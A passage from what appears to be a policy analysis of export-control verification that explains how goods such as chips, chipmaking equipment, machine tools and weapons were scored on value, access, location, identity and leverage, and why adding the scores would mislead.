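| Common electronic parts | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Only the value scores come from arithmetic, and those for chipmaking equipment and weapons are rough because they assume that factories hold expensive machines, bases hold expensive aircraft and depots hold cheap rifles. SIPRI's survey and interviews support the low access scores for weapons, although few buyers in the survey refused inspections outright. The low location score for chipmaking equipment is based on Aarne and Grunewald's account of how factories break the rules.

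The remaining scores are judgements, and some could easily change. Chips get "medium" for leverage because a front company doesn't need a second delivery, and "medium" for access because contracts that work in Malaysia may not work in China. Machine tools would score "high" on identity and leverage if every manufacturer adopted DMG MORI's procedure and independent repairers could not get parts. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because chipmaking equipment does well in three of the five columns, but a location audit would still miss the breach that worries governments most.
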